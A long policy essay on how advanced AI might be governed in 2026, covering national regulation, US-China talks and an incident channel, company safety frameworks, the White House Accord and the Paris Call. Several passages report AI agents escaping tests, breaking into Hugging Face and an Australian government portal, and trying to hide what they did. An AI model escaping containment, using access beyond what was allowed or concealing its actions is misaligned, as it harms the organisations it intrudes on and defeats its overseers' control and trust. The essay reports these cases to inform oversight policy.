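The draft halt treaty would require the United States and China to stop together, and neither government has offered to. Supporters of national regulation start from what governments are already willing to do. Each country would write its own AI rules, as it does for medicines and banks, and rivals would talk directly about the few dangers that worry them both. The American government openly argues for this approach, and Russia's position is similar.

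### Why national legislatures should decide

AI rules affect who bears the risks and who gets the benefits. If a legislature makes developers test a model for another six months, some people are safer and others wait longer for a useful product. Voters who dislike that choice can replace their legislators, but not the staff of an international agency. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, made this argument to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. According to A News, he said American representatives would legislate for Americans and other governments should do the same for their own people.

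American policy could well change this way. Trump's party suffered losses in the November midterm elections, and VOA quotes a Democratic congresswoman who wants Congress to ban superintelligence without waiting for 2027. The argument is much weaker for China, where voters can't remove the government.

States also disagree about values. China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, told the Council that technology companies should fight misinformation and hate speech. The US Constitution protects most such speech from the government. A global regulator would have to choose between these views or write rules vague enough for both countries to accept. But this is mainly an argument for national rules on what AI may say and do for its users. Governments that disagree about free speech can still agree that they don't want to lose control of a superhuman system.

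Countries can also try different rules and correct them. If the European Commission's compute threshold turns out to be wrong, the Commission can review it without asking the United States or China, whereas a threshold set by treaty changes only when the parties agree.

Differences between countries' models can be useful. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions, its co-founder told the Council (The Indian Express, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). If a worldwide rule had required the American restrictions, Hugging Face would not have had that tool. However, an attacker could also use the less restricted model.

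But supporters of a halt are right that trial and error works only if people survive the errors. This is probably the biggest weakness in the case for leaving development rules to each country.

That leaves direct talks between rivals, which don't require either side to accept a regulator. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists dangers that concern both countries, including attacks on infrastructure, biological weapons and AI agents that get out of control. In the article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He thought talks were easier, partly because Trump is confident that the United States is ahead.

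### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

France, which held the Council's presidency that month, called the meeting. It was the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Earlier meetings, in 2023 and 2024, covered AI more generally.

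The French government argued that the subject belonged in a body responsible for peace and security because AI makes expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry available to more people. According to Financial Express' *AI leaders warn UN over 'killer robots'*, the foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the present to the early days of nuclear technology. He wanted governments to write common rules within the UN, and said AI's capabilities should advance at the same pace as people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. Taken literally, that principle would already require some developers to slow down. Yet France wasn't among the first signatories of the Call for Control, which asked for much less.

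Britain wasn't among them either. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that governments could not "outsource to private companies the first duty of government", which is to protect people. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out his three priorities: rigorous testing of frontier models, enough access for governments to see what companies are doing, and stronger defences for infrastructure and banks. In 2027 Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Miliband said it would work towards a single set of global principles and standards. This is closer to the American position than it sounds because it would need no new agency, but Kratsios might still object to the word "global".

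Kratsios said the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control" of superintelligence, by which he meant AI in general. He argued that fast progress did not justify pausing development or building new global structures, and that international dialogue must not drift towards global governance. He wanted the UN to help countries share good practices and build their own expertise, because "you cannot govern technology you do not understand".

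That last argument applies to national governments too. Few understand frontier models better than a well-staffed UN agency would, and METR's work at Anthropic suggests that even specialists depend on what a developer lets them see. By this standard, most countries aren't yet ready to govern the technology at home.

Russia's deputy representative also wanted each state to decide how people keep control of AI. He said international dialogue should take place between governments and proceed by consensus, according to the Chinese-language report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* by 尚 and 谭 (2026). Consensus would give every participant a veto, as it does in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

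Fu Cong called for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders. He also attacked exclusive "small circles" in technology, which he said served some large powers' quest for "digital hegemony". dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* took this as a reference to the United States. He would presumably object just as strongly to a chip agreement among American allies like the one Belfield proposes.

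The company executives who briefed the Council wanted common standards for testing models, so their position was closer to that of Britain and France than to that of their own government. The meeting was a briefing, so the Council had nothing to vote on.

### American rules at home

Trump told the General Assembly the day before that his government would encourage AI rather than restrain it, and would watch it closely through the Department of Justice, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Developers have few federal duties. The White House order of June 2026 rules out compulsory licensing, the White House Accord is voluntary, and Congress hasn't passed the ban proposed by Sanders and Casar.

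Some states have gone further. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will give developers 72 hours to report such incidents.

The federal government has strict rules on exporting advanced AI chips, but these mostly restrict foreign buyers. Kratsios recommends national regulation to other countries, while his own government has left most AI regulation to the states. The country with the most frontier developers is therefore not yet a good example of national regulation, though this doesn't refute the case for it.

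### China's policy

China's government calls for more international governance than the US government does. In May 2026 Fu said China supported a central role for the United Nations, according to *China calls for equitable sharing of AI-driven digital dividends* in People's Daily. In another Council debate in November, he called for the UN to be the main channel for governing technology worldwide. China's 2024 General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building had more than 140 co-sponsors.

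Xi Jinping presented a fuller programme at China's World AI Conference in 2026, including help for poorer countries, support for the UN process, and a new World AI Cooperation Organization. Fu later described the programme to representatives of more than 70 countries and international organisations, as Pogled.info's *Китай проведе брифинг в ООН по Световната конференция за ИИ* reports in Bulgarian. The new organisation could carry out some of the UN's plans or compete with the UN for members and money.

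These proposals are mostly about access to AI and cooperation on its use. They would give poorer countries training and technology, but they wouldn't send inspectors into Chinese laboratories or make Chinese developers slow down. Fu said at the September meeting that countries should give development and security equal weight. In November he warned against stretching national security too far and against building technological barriers, according to Sada El-Balad's *الصين*. China and the United States therefore agree that development should continue, and they disagree largely about who should lead the discussion and who should have access.

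In practice, China also relies on national regulation, and it has more rules than the American federal government. It regulates algorithms and training data and requires clear labels on AI-generated content. But the Chinese state newspaper Global Times made one of the better arguments against relying on national regulation alone when it warned, in *Make AI governance a new ‘intersection’ for global cooperation*, that gaps in any one country's rules could become a source of risk for the whole world.

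### The Delhi declaration

In February 2026 both powers signed a declaration at India's AI summit. Negotiators had the support of 70 countries by the planned last day and extended the summit to settle the wording. A clause making the guidelines voluntary won over twelve reluctant countries, including the United States, and 88 countries signed, according to Expreso's *El mundo se da la mano para establecer límites* (2026).

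The declaration calls for effective human supervision of important decisions in courts, health care, lending and public services, and for people to be able to get an explanation of these decisions and appeal against them. It also sets up a charter to help poorer countries get chips on fair terms and a "Trusted AI Commons", where countries can share ways of finding faults before they become dangerous.

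Expreso calls it the largest diplomatic agreement on AI so far, which may be right by number of signatures. But most of these provisions are standards for how AI is used or promises to share, and a developer could train a superhuman system without breaking any of them. Washington's change of mind also shows that in February it would accept a common text with no obligations.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

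The arrangement between the United States and China is narrower than the Delhi declaration and might be more useful. Their officials discussed AI during trade consultations just before Xi's visit to Washington in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the summit the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November.

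Each government then published its own account. The White House called the first part the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term. The Chinese foreign ministry called it the "China-US AI Dialogue" and wrote of "AI incidents". Apart from the name, the accounts are similar. Neither made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other, as Berkowitz noticed at the time. The American definition of "super intelligence" doesn't clarify which incidents count, because it covers almost any program that makes predictions or recommendations.

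Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had worked on the channel before the summit, said in November that he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. The channel would let either side warn the other promptly about a serious incident. But on 17 November, two days before Trump and Xi met again, public statements still didn't specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

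### What came out of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting included promises of more cooperation on AI and an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" between the two countries. Neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

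The most specific result comes from a television interview that Bessent gave the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he describes the agreement in two ways, saying that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first description would cover a drone choosing one target, whereas the second might cover only the start of an offensive. A person can also be "involved" without making the decision, for example by watching a screen while the system carries out its own plan.

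VOA found no mention of the agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Bessent's account is still plausible, because Fu had told the Security Council in September that people must always keep the final decision on military uses of AI, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026). Fu's wording is stronger than Bessent's, and nobody can tell which version the leaders accepted without a written text.

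On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, according to Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026). That statement was easy to write because their countries had endorsed it before. A statement on military AI would have needed new definitions, and there may not have been time to work them out in an hour.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than an enemy. He thinks commanders under pressure could come to rely on its advice unless governments define which decisions people must make. He also said there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. American and Chinese officers could work on such scenarios together without either side giving up any weapons.

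In November, therefore, the two governments reached an oral understanding on military decisions, which only the American side has reported, and made a general promise of more cooperation. It isn't publicly known whether the dialogue held its own session. By early December neither government had published rules for the incident channel or shown that it was working. Officials may have agreed on more in private, but a company or a third country can't rely on rules it hasn't seen. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

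### What the channel has to define

"Incident" may be the hardest term to define. The investment fund manager Stephen Wu, in written comments to AFP that The Straits Times published, asked whether it meant a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. Before the September summit, officials had discussed covering AI incidents serious enough to be a matter of national security. This would keep the number of alerts manageable, but it might exclude near misses, which the European Code of Practice also leaves out of its incident reports.

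Yoshua Bengio asked the Security Council for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The two governments could begin with a short list of cases instead of a general definition. Obvious cases would include an AI agent inside the other country's power grid and the theft of a frontier model's weights by a criminal group.

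They also have to decide who answers the AI channel. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, is a sensible choice for a market crash but less suited to an intrusion into a radar network. The two militaries have a separate working group on crisis communication, which met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). A runaway commercial agent could look like a military attack, so the officials on the AI channel would need to be able to reach the officers on the military one within minutes.

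Suppose an American company's agent escapes from a test and enters the control system of a Chinese electricity company. Chinese engineers notice it first, and Beijing asks Washington whether this is an attack. American officials may know nothing about it, because the developer hasn't noticed the escape or hasn't reported it. Under California's law, the company would normally have 15 days to tell the state. A bilateral channel can't be faster than each country's reporting rules, which is a good reason to treat national regulation and talks between rivals as one policy.

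Even a quick answer might not be enough, because a government that had ordered the attack would also blame a runaway agent. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, supports a hotline but thinks it is unclear how either side would assure the other that an attack wasn't deliberate. A useful procedure would therefore specify what evidence must come with a warning, such as the addresses the agent was using and proof that the developer had stopped it. It would also set deadlines, perhaps one hour for a first message and a day for a fuller account, since "promptly" is too vague for engineers deciding whether to disconnect a city.

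### Deciding for other countries

The main objection to national regulation is that some countries' decisions bind everyone else. In June 2026 the United States restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models. A foreign hospital or bank that relied on one of them could complain to its own legislature, but that legislature couldn't reverse the decision.

Washington did something similar with chips in November. A new rule requires licences to ship advanced American AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from renting them there. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. A Brazilian data centre company may therefore need a US licence for chips that an American competitor in the same city can import without one. Brazilians cannot vote on the rule, though there may be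 good security reasons for it.

AI systems can cause harm across borders as easily as people can access them across borders. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister said that an OpenAI agent had entered a government website in June and read files that weren't public. Australia has capable regulators, but they didn't prevent this. Barbados has far fewer resources. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants the right to switch off any AI system her government buys, and wants an AI company to pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank. Berliner Zeitung also reports her complaint that small states often have no say in the rules that affect them.

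Supporters of national regulation can answer much of this. A global body would also bind countries that disagree with it, and Barbados would have one vote among 193 in the General Assembly and usually none in the Security Council. A country that loses access to one supplier can turn to another, as Hugging Face did, or use an open-weight model that no government can withdraw. Kratsios told the Council that countries should build their own infrastructure and expertise, and Fu said they should be free to choose whose technology they use. Mottley's shutdown right is itself national regulation. She can refuse to buy any system that lacks it, although a small customer may have to accept worse terms or pay more.

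The reply works less well for compensation. Barbados can pass a law that makes developers pay for the damage their agents do, but its courts can collect only from property they can reach, and a company in San Francisco may have none on the island. The United States would have to allow Barbadian judgments to be enforced on its territory, or write liability into its own law. The two governments could agree to this without a global regulator, but Barbados has little to offer in return.

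The reply fails when the decision is whether to build general superhuman AI. Neither choosing another supplier nor having the right to switch off its own systems protects a country from a system that somebody else runs. American voters can remove the people who allowed the system, but they are about 4% of the world's population, and everyone else would share the consequences.

Talks between rivals help other countries a little, because those countries are safer if the United States and China keep each other's systems under control. But they would have to trust that the two governments had discussed the right dangers, and neither government has promised to tell them what was discussed. Even if the incident channel had existed in June, it wouldn't have warned Australia about the agent on its website, because it connects only Washington and Beijing.

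## The case for standards set by the companies

The developer of an AI model is usually in the best position to notice that something is wrong, and somebody has to notice before a channel between Washington and Beijing can carry a warning. The company keeps the records of what its models did, employs the people who trained them and can switch them off. Supporters of company standards therefore want developers to write the rules for building powerful AI, at least until governments understand it better. The Trump administration mostly agrees. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

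### What companies can do that governments can't

A regulator has to base its rules on things it can measure from outside, such as compute. A developer can see that a new training method has made a model much better at hacking and start testing for that ability the same week. Outsiders get this kind of information only with the developer's help, as METR did at Anthropic.

Companies can also act quickly. OpenAI worked out on 20 July 2026 that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, and on 18 August, sooner than most parliaments could have passed a law, it announced a two-week pause in part of its training.

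A company's rules apply wherever it works. If OpenAI decides to isolate new models during testing, the decision covers its data centres in every country and the months of internal use that may fall outside the EU's AI Act. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so an agreement among them could deal with much of the danger without the consent of 193 governments. The companies also have a commercial reason to keep such an agreement, because a bank will hesitate to buy an AI agent that might break into other people's systems.

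These are real advantages. But a company that can tighten a rule in a few weeks can loosen it just as fast.

### How a company safety framework works

AI companies set out most of their rules in a safety framework, a public document that links what a model can do to the safeguards it needs. Each company sets a threshold for a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and tests new models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place, and its leaders decide whether to release the model, hold it back or stop work on it.

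The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the improvement of AI itself. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. OpenAI must have strong enough safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold. For a model that reaches the Critical threshold, it also needs safeguards during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified them.

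OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement matter most for general superhuman AI. A model reaches the High threshold if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. One sign of a Critical model is that it lets the company produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps doing so for several months. These thresholds are much more specific than the Seoul commitments. But OpenAI would see that sign only after months of such fast progress, which would be late to start designing safeguards.

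A group of OpenAI staff reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders decide, and the board can overrule them. In September 2026 OpenAI rated a model's hacking abilities Critical for the first time. It released the model, GPT-6 Astra, in a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, and gave only a small group of testers access to its full abilities, according to OpenAI and Axios. The framework set conditions for this release but didn't prevent it. Axios had reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack.

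Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Under it, the company writes Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out the protections it plans, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. The policy also separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Both companies make exceptions in case rivals are less careful. OpenAI's 2025 text lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI says so publicly and stays more careful than the rival. The news site Semafor reported that Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. These exceptions make sense for each company, since a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But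 they are a serious weakness for the industry, because one careless company can give all the others a reason to lower their standards.

### What the companies ask of governments

The heads of the leading companies don't claim that their own standards are enough. In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Sam Altman and two other OpenAI founders proposed an international authority, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, to oversee any project above a threshold of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they released their models. It would not regulate less capable models, and each country would decide what an AI may say. The founders also suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how fast AI's capabilities grow each year, and that companies could start following the future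 agency's rules voluntarily.

Dario Amodei returned to the question of speed on 12 September 2026 in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps:

- Each company lets independent evaluators work inside it.
- The companies coordinate the pace of development.
- Governments cooperate worldwide.

According to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*, the evaluators would have employee-like access so that they could check whether a company follows its safety practices and report misbehaviour by its models. Anthropic promised to do this on its own, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. METR's experience at Anthropic shows that the arrangement would also need a rule on what the company may redact.

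American competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, so a joint pact to delay new models could look like a cartel. Amodei therefore asked the US government to loosen antitrust restrictions for work on AI safety. CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) quotes Altman as agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted that "Dario is right".

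Staff of AI companies made their own appeal in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Their views are useful because they know about work the public hasn't seen. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, went much further than the executives. He said in September that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

Some companies disagree. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied in September that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He seems to think each company can judge for itself when to wait. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, called Amodei's antitrust request a red flag.

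Altman and Amodei took their proposals to the UN Security Council on 23 September. Altman said that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" if AI is to be democratic, and that governments accountable to the public should help shape them. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported that Amodei asked for agreements that ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, stronger systems for evaluation and verification, and an international way to report serious safety incidents. The weapons ban would add most to the Biological Weapons Convention if it covered companies and private groups as well as states. The other three requests would give outsiders more power to check the companies. Neither executive risked much by asking, because American policy rules out a global regulator, but the requests still make it harder for their companies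 to oppose such rules later.

### The White House Accord

Six days after the Council met, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI, and with Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. The one-page Accord makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. Its main clauses, quoted in the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), set out four layers of control.

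**Internal controls.** Each company will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The Accord mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples. The controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This is the most demanding promise in the document, because the companies are promising a result and not only a procedure. It also applies during training, when a model can already do harm. But the signatories set no threshold at which a company must stop, and didn't agree what should happen if a model breaks into a system anyway.

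Each company will empower an internal team to check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems. Most large developers probably have such a team already. The clause would matter if "empower" meant that the team could stop a training run, but the signatories did not say whether it does.

Each company will work with an independent auditor or evaluator, who will assess whether the company's controls work as intended, not whether its models are safe. A company with modest controls could pass if those controls work perfectly. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the signatories created no common government-appointed auditor and chose no single testing method. Two companies could therefore both get good reports even though their results can't be compared.

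**An independent board committee** at each company will receive the reports and make sure the company deals with any problems. Its independence depends on who controls the company. Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who oppose him. None of the four layers sends an auditor's findings to a government or to the public.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards and good practices. The signatories accepted that it might later make sense to turn the four layers into law, and the companies said they would carry them out whether or not the law required it. The four layers place no duty on the government. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it created no new legal requirements. The companies set no date for appointing an auditor or a committee,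 and they face no penalty for failing to appoint either.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) contrasts this with the White House order of June, which set up a voluntary scheme for the government itself to examine frontier models before release. The law firm thinks the White House has since moved towards what Trump calls "self-policing". On 4 October Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, who have 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. They could still recommend something stricter.

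### The Paris Call

Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, executives, researchers and others on 9 November 2026, some in Paris and some by video. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which was new in that governments and companies made promises in the same document. The French presidency described it as the first declaration to gather commitments from AI companies to promote a coordinated international response, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). That description is generous, since companies from several continents had signed the Seoul commitments two years earlier.

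Two published copies of the Paris Call list different signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) and ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia). Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out Sakana AI. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Accord and the Paris Call, and no Chinese company is listed as a signatory to either.

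The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the subjects that need "tangible and immediate results", and the Canadian copy doesn't. The difference may only be a late edit, but verification is one of the hardest subjects in any agreement on AI.

The signatories grouped their promises under three headings.

**Evaluation.** Governments, researchers and developers will set up a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control. They will publish the "non-sensitive" results in a standard format in a public collection. This could make different companies' results comparable, which the Accord does not do. But the signatories didn't settle who decides what is sensitive. If each company decides for itself, the collection may leave out the most informative results.

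The signatories promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. This promise has substance in the EU, where the AI Act applies, but very little in a country that has no such standards. Governments "recognize the need" for laws that make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. That doesn't oblige them to pass such a law, though one could help the bank in Barbados.

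Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks. They also promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing practices. A company that now allows very little outside testing could therefore continue to do so.

The promise on shutdown is firmer. Developers will set up ways to stop models they control, "including during training and internal use". None of the four development texts compared earlier sets out such a mechanism, so this is probably the Call's most useful clause. The clause can't cover copies of an open-weight model that other people run. Developers only "acknowledge" the danger that people will remove such models' safeguards, and they add that open-weight development has benefits worth keeping.

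**Warnings.** The signatories commit to sharing information, and they see value in agreeing how to classify incidents and in reporting serious ones promptly. They include "precursor signals of serious harm" among the incidents, which could cover some of the near misses that the EU's Code leaves out. But they only promise to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. Governments commit more firmly to giving whistleblowers confidential channels, so that employees can report dangers without losing their jobs or facing prosecution.

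| Subject | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Auditor checks the company's controls | Developers support tests of models where "appropriate" |
| Shutdown | No specific promise | Developers must be able to stop models they control |
| Incident reports | No promise to tell outsiders | General promise to share information |
| Liability | Not covered | Governments recognise the need for clear laws |
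| Whistleblowers | Not covered | Governments promise confidential channels |
| Deadline | None | None |
| Penalty | None | None |

### The companies' record

The best evidence for company standards is that developers gave up something valuable in 2026 when no law required it. Besides the two-week pause, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. After another incident in September, OpenAI said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models, and resume training only when confident in additional safeguards. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters.

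Withholding that model is the most impressive of these decisions. A short pause in training delays a company slightly, but cancelling a release also loses it sales and gives its competitors an opening. The company found a problem before release and acted on it, as a safety framework is supposed to ensure. Most of the pauses, however, followed incidents that the companies had failed to prevent.

In July hundreds of OpenAI agents escaped from a test, broke into Hugging Face together and tried to hide what they had done. OpenAI later confirmed that software built on its models had earlier targeted another website. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had breached three companies during tests, after a configuration error gave it internet access. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that Meta also revealed that its AI had hacked another organisation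 during testing.

The companies deserve some credit for publishing these failures. But the Hugging Face case weakens the argument that developers know their systems best. Hugging Face knew about the break-in first, although OpenAI had the records, and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

Australia's experience was worse. In June, an OpenAI agent entered a government website, a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach straight away, and the public found out only about three months later. The Accord contains no promise to warn a foreign government, and the Paris Call sets no deadline for doing so.

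Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is a different kind of evidence, because no test or filter had failed. Anthropic argued that the least careful developers could otherwise set the pace. That is a serious reason, and Amodei's later call for a joint slowdown is consistent with it. But a promise to pause matters most when pausing would put a company at a large disadvantage, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as competition increased that disadvantage.

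The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, has graded companies' practices more systematically. For the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, it collected evidence on eight companies from public documents and a questionnaire. The evidence covered 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and the sharing of information. Eight outside experts then graded the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies each got a D or D−. No company got better than a D on existential safety, which includes plans for keeping control of systems at least as capable as people.

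The institute's own views may have influenced its choice of indicators, and a careful company can score badly if it publishes little. The grades also predate 2026. Still, the gap between the best and worst companies is informative. If each company sets its own standard, the standards will differ, and even the most careful company can't protect the public from the risks the least careful one takes.

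### Promises without penalties

Critics of the Paris Call mostly like its contents. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*) that he objected to nothing in the statement. He thinks it will fail because no regulator will follow up, and says voluntary standards have failed before. The French AI safety group CeSIA also says the Call lacks enforcement power. The signatories didn't agree on shared limits to risk, so even a willing regulator would have trouble showing that a company had broken its commitments.

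Supporters can answer that while Congress does nothing, a weak promise is better than none. A public commitment gives employees, customers and journalists something to hold a company to, and legislators can later copy whatever works. This argument is good if companies' promises lead to laws, but not if governments use them as a reason not to legislate, which Vance's remarks suggest the White House is tempted to do.

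Gomez worries instead that a few Silicon Valley companies want to set the rules and then "pull up the ladder behind them". The rules could shut out smaller competitors even if the companies wrote them in good faith. An audit that costs $20 million, to take an invented figure, is easily affordable for OpenAI but could put a start-up out of business. Engineers at a leading company will also tend to choose tests that suit the models they know. An antitrust exemption would let the companies make these choices together, in private.

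The usual reply is to exempt small developers by applying strict rules only above a high threshold, as OpenAI's founders proposed in 2023. A government could also limit the antitrust exemption to safety and send its own officials to the meetings. These measures would help, though the companies would still know far more than the officials. Gomez has his own interests, because Cohere competes with the companies he criticises. Governments are not always neutral either. Canada signed the Paris Call alongside Cohere shortly after announcing that it would invest $1.6 billion in the company.

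California has tried to combine the companies' knowledge with the force of law. Under its transparency act, the largest developers write their own safety frameworks but must follow what they publish or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small fine for companies with revenues in the tens of billions of dollars. A developer may also change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

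## Can development in many places be found and counted?

Every proposal, from a UN framework to a halt, requires somebody to know who is training the most capable models and roughly how much compute they have. California, for example, can fine a developer for ignoring its own safety framework only if the state knows that the developer exists. Some people think this knowledge is feasible to get, because frontier training needs rare chips and sites too large to hide. Others think that expertise, hardware and model weights are spreading too fast for any authority to keep count.

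Another reason for optimism, Ansari adds, is that compute is easier to count than training data or a model's abilities. Ansari considers Mueller's sceptical argument the strongest. Mueller says that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so a government that wanted to control it would have to control networked computers in general. The two sides often seem to have different systems in mind. A government might well find the first model with a new ability but have no hope of finding the hundredth.

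### Where development happens

The United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models, according to a chart by the writer Dror Poleg with data to August 2026. The data come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, chips and data centres. They cover only the models in Epoch's database, so they could miss an unannounced model.

The hardware is in much the same places. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

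Chip production is even more concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI (2026). China's main alternative is Huawei. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so Epoch also counts production in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. By that measure, it expects Huawei to produce about 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor, and Epoch expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

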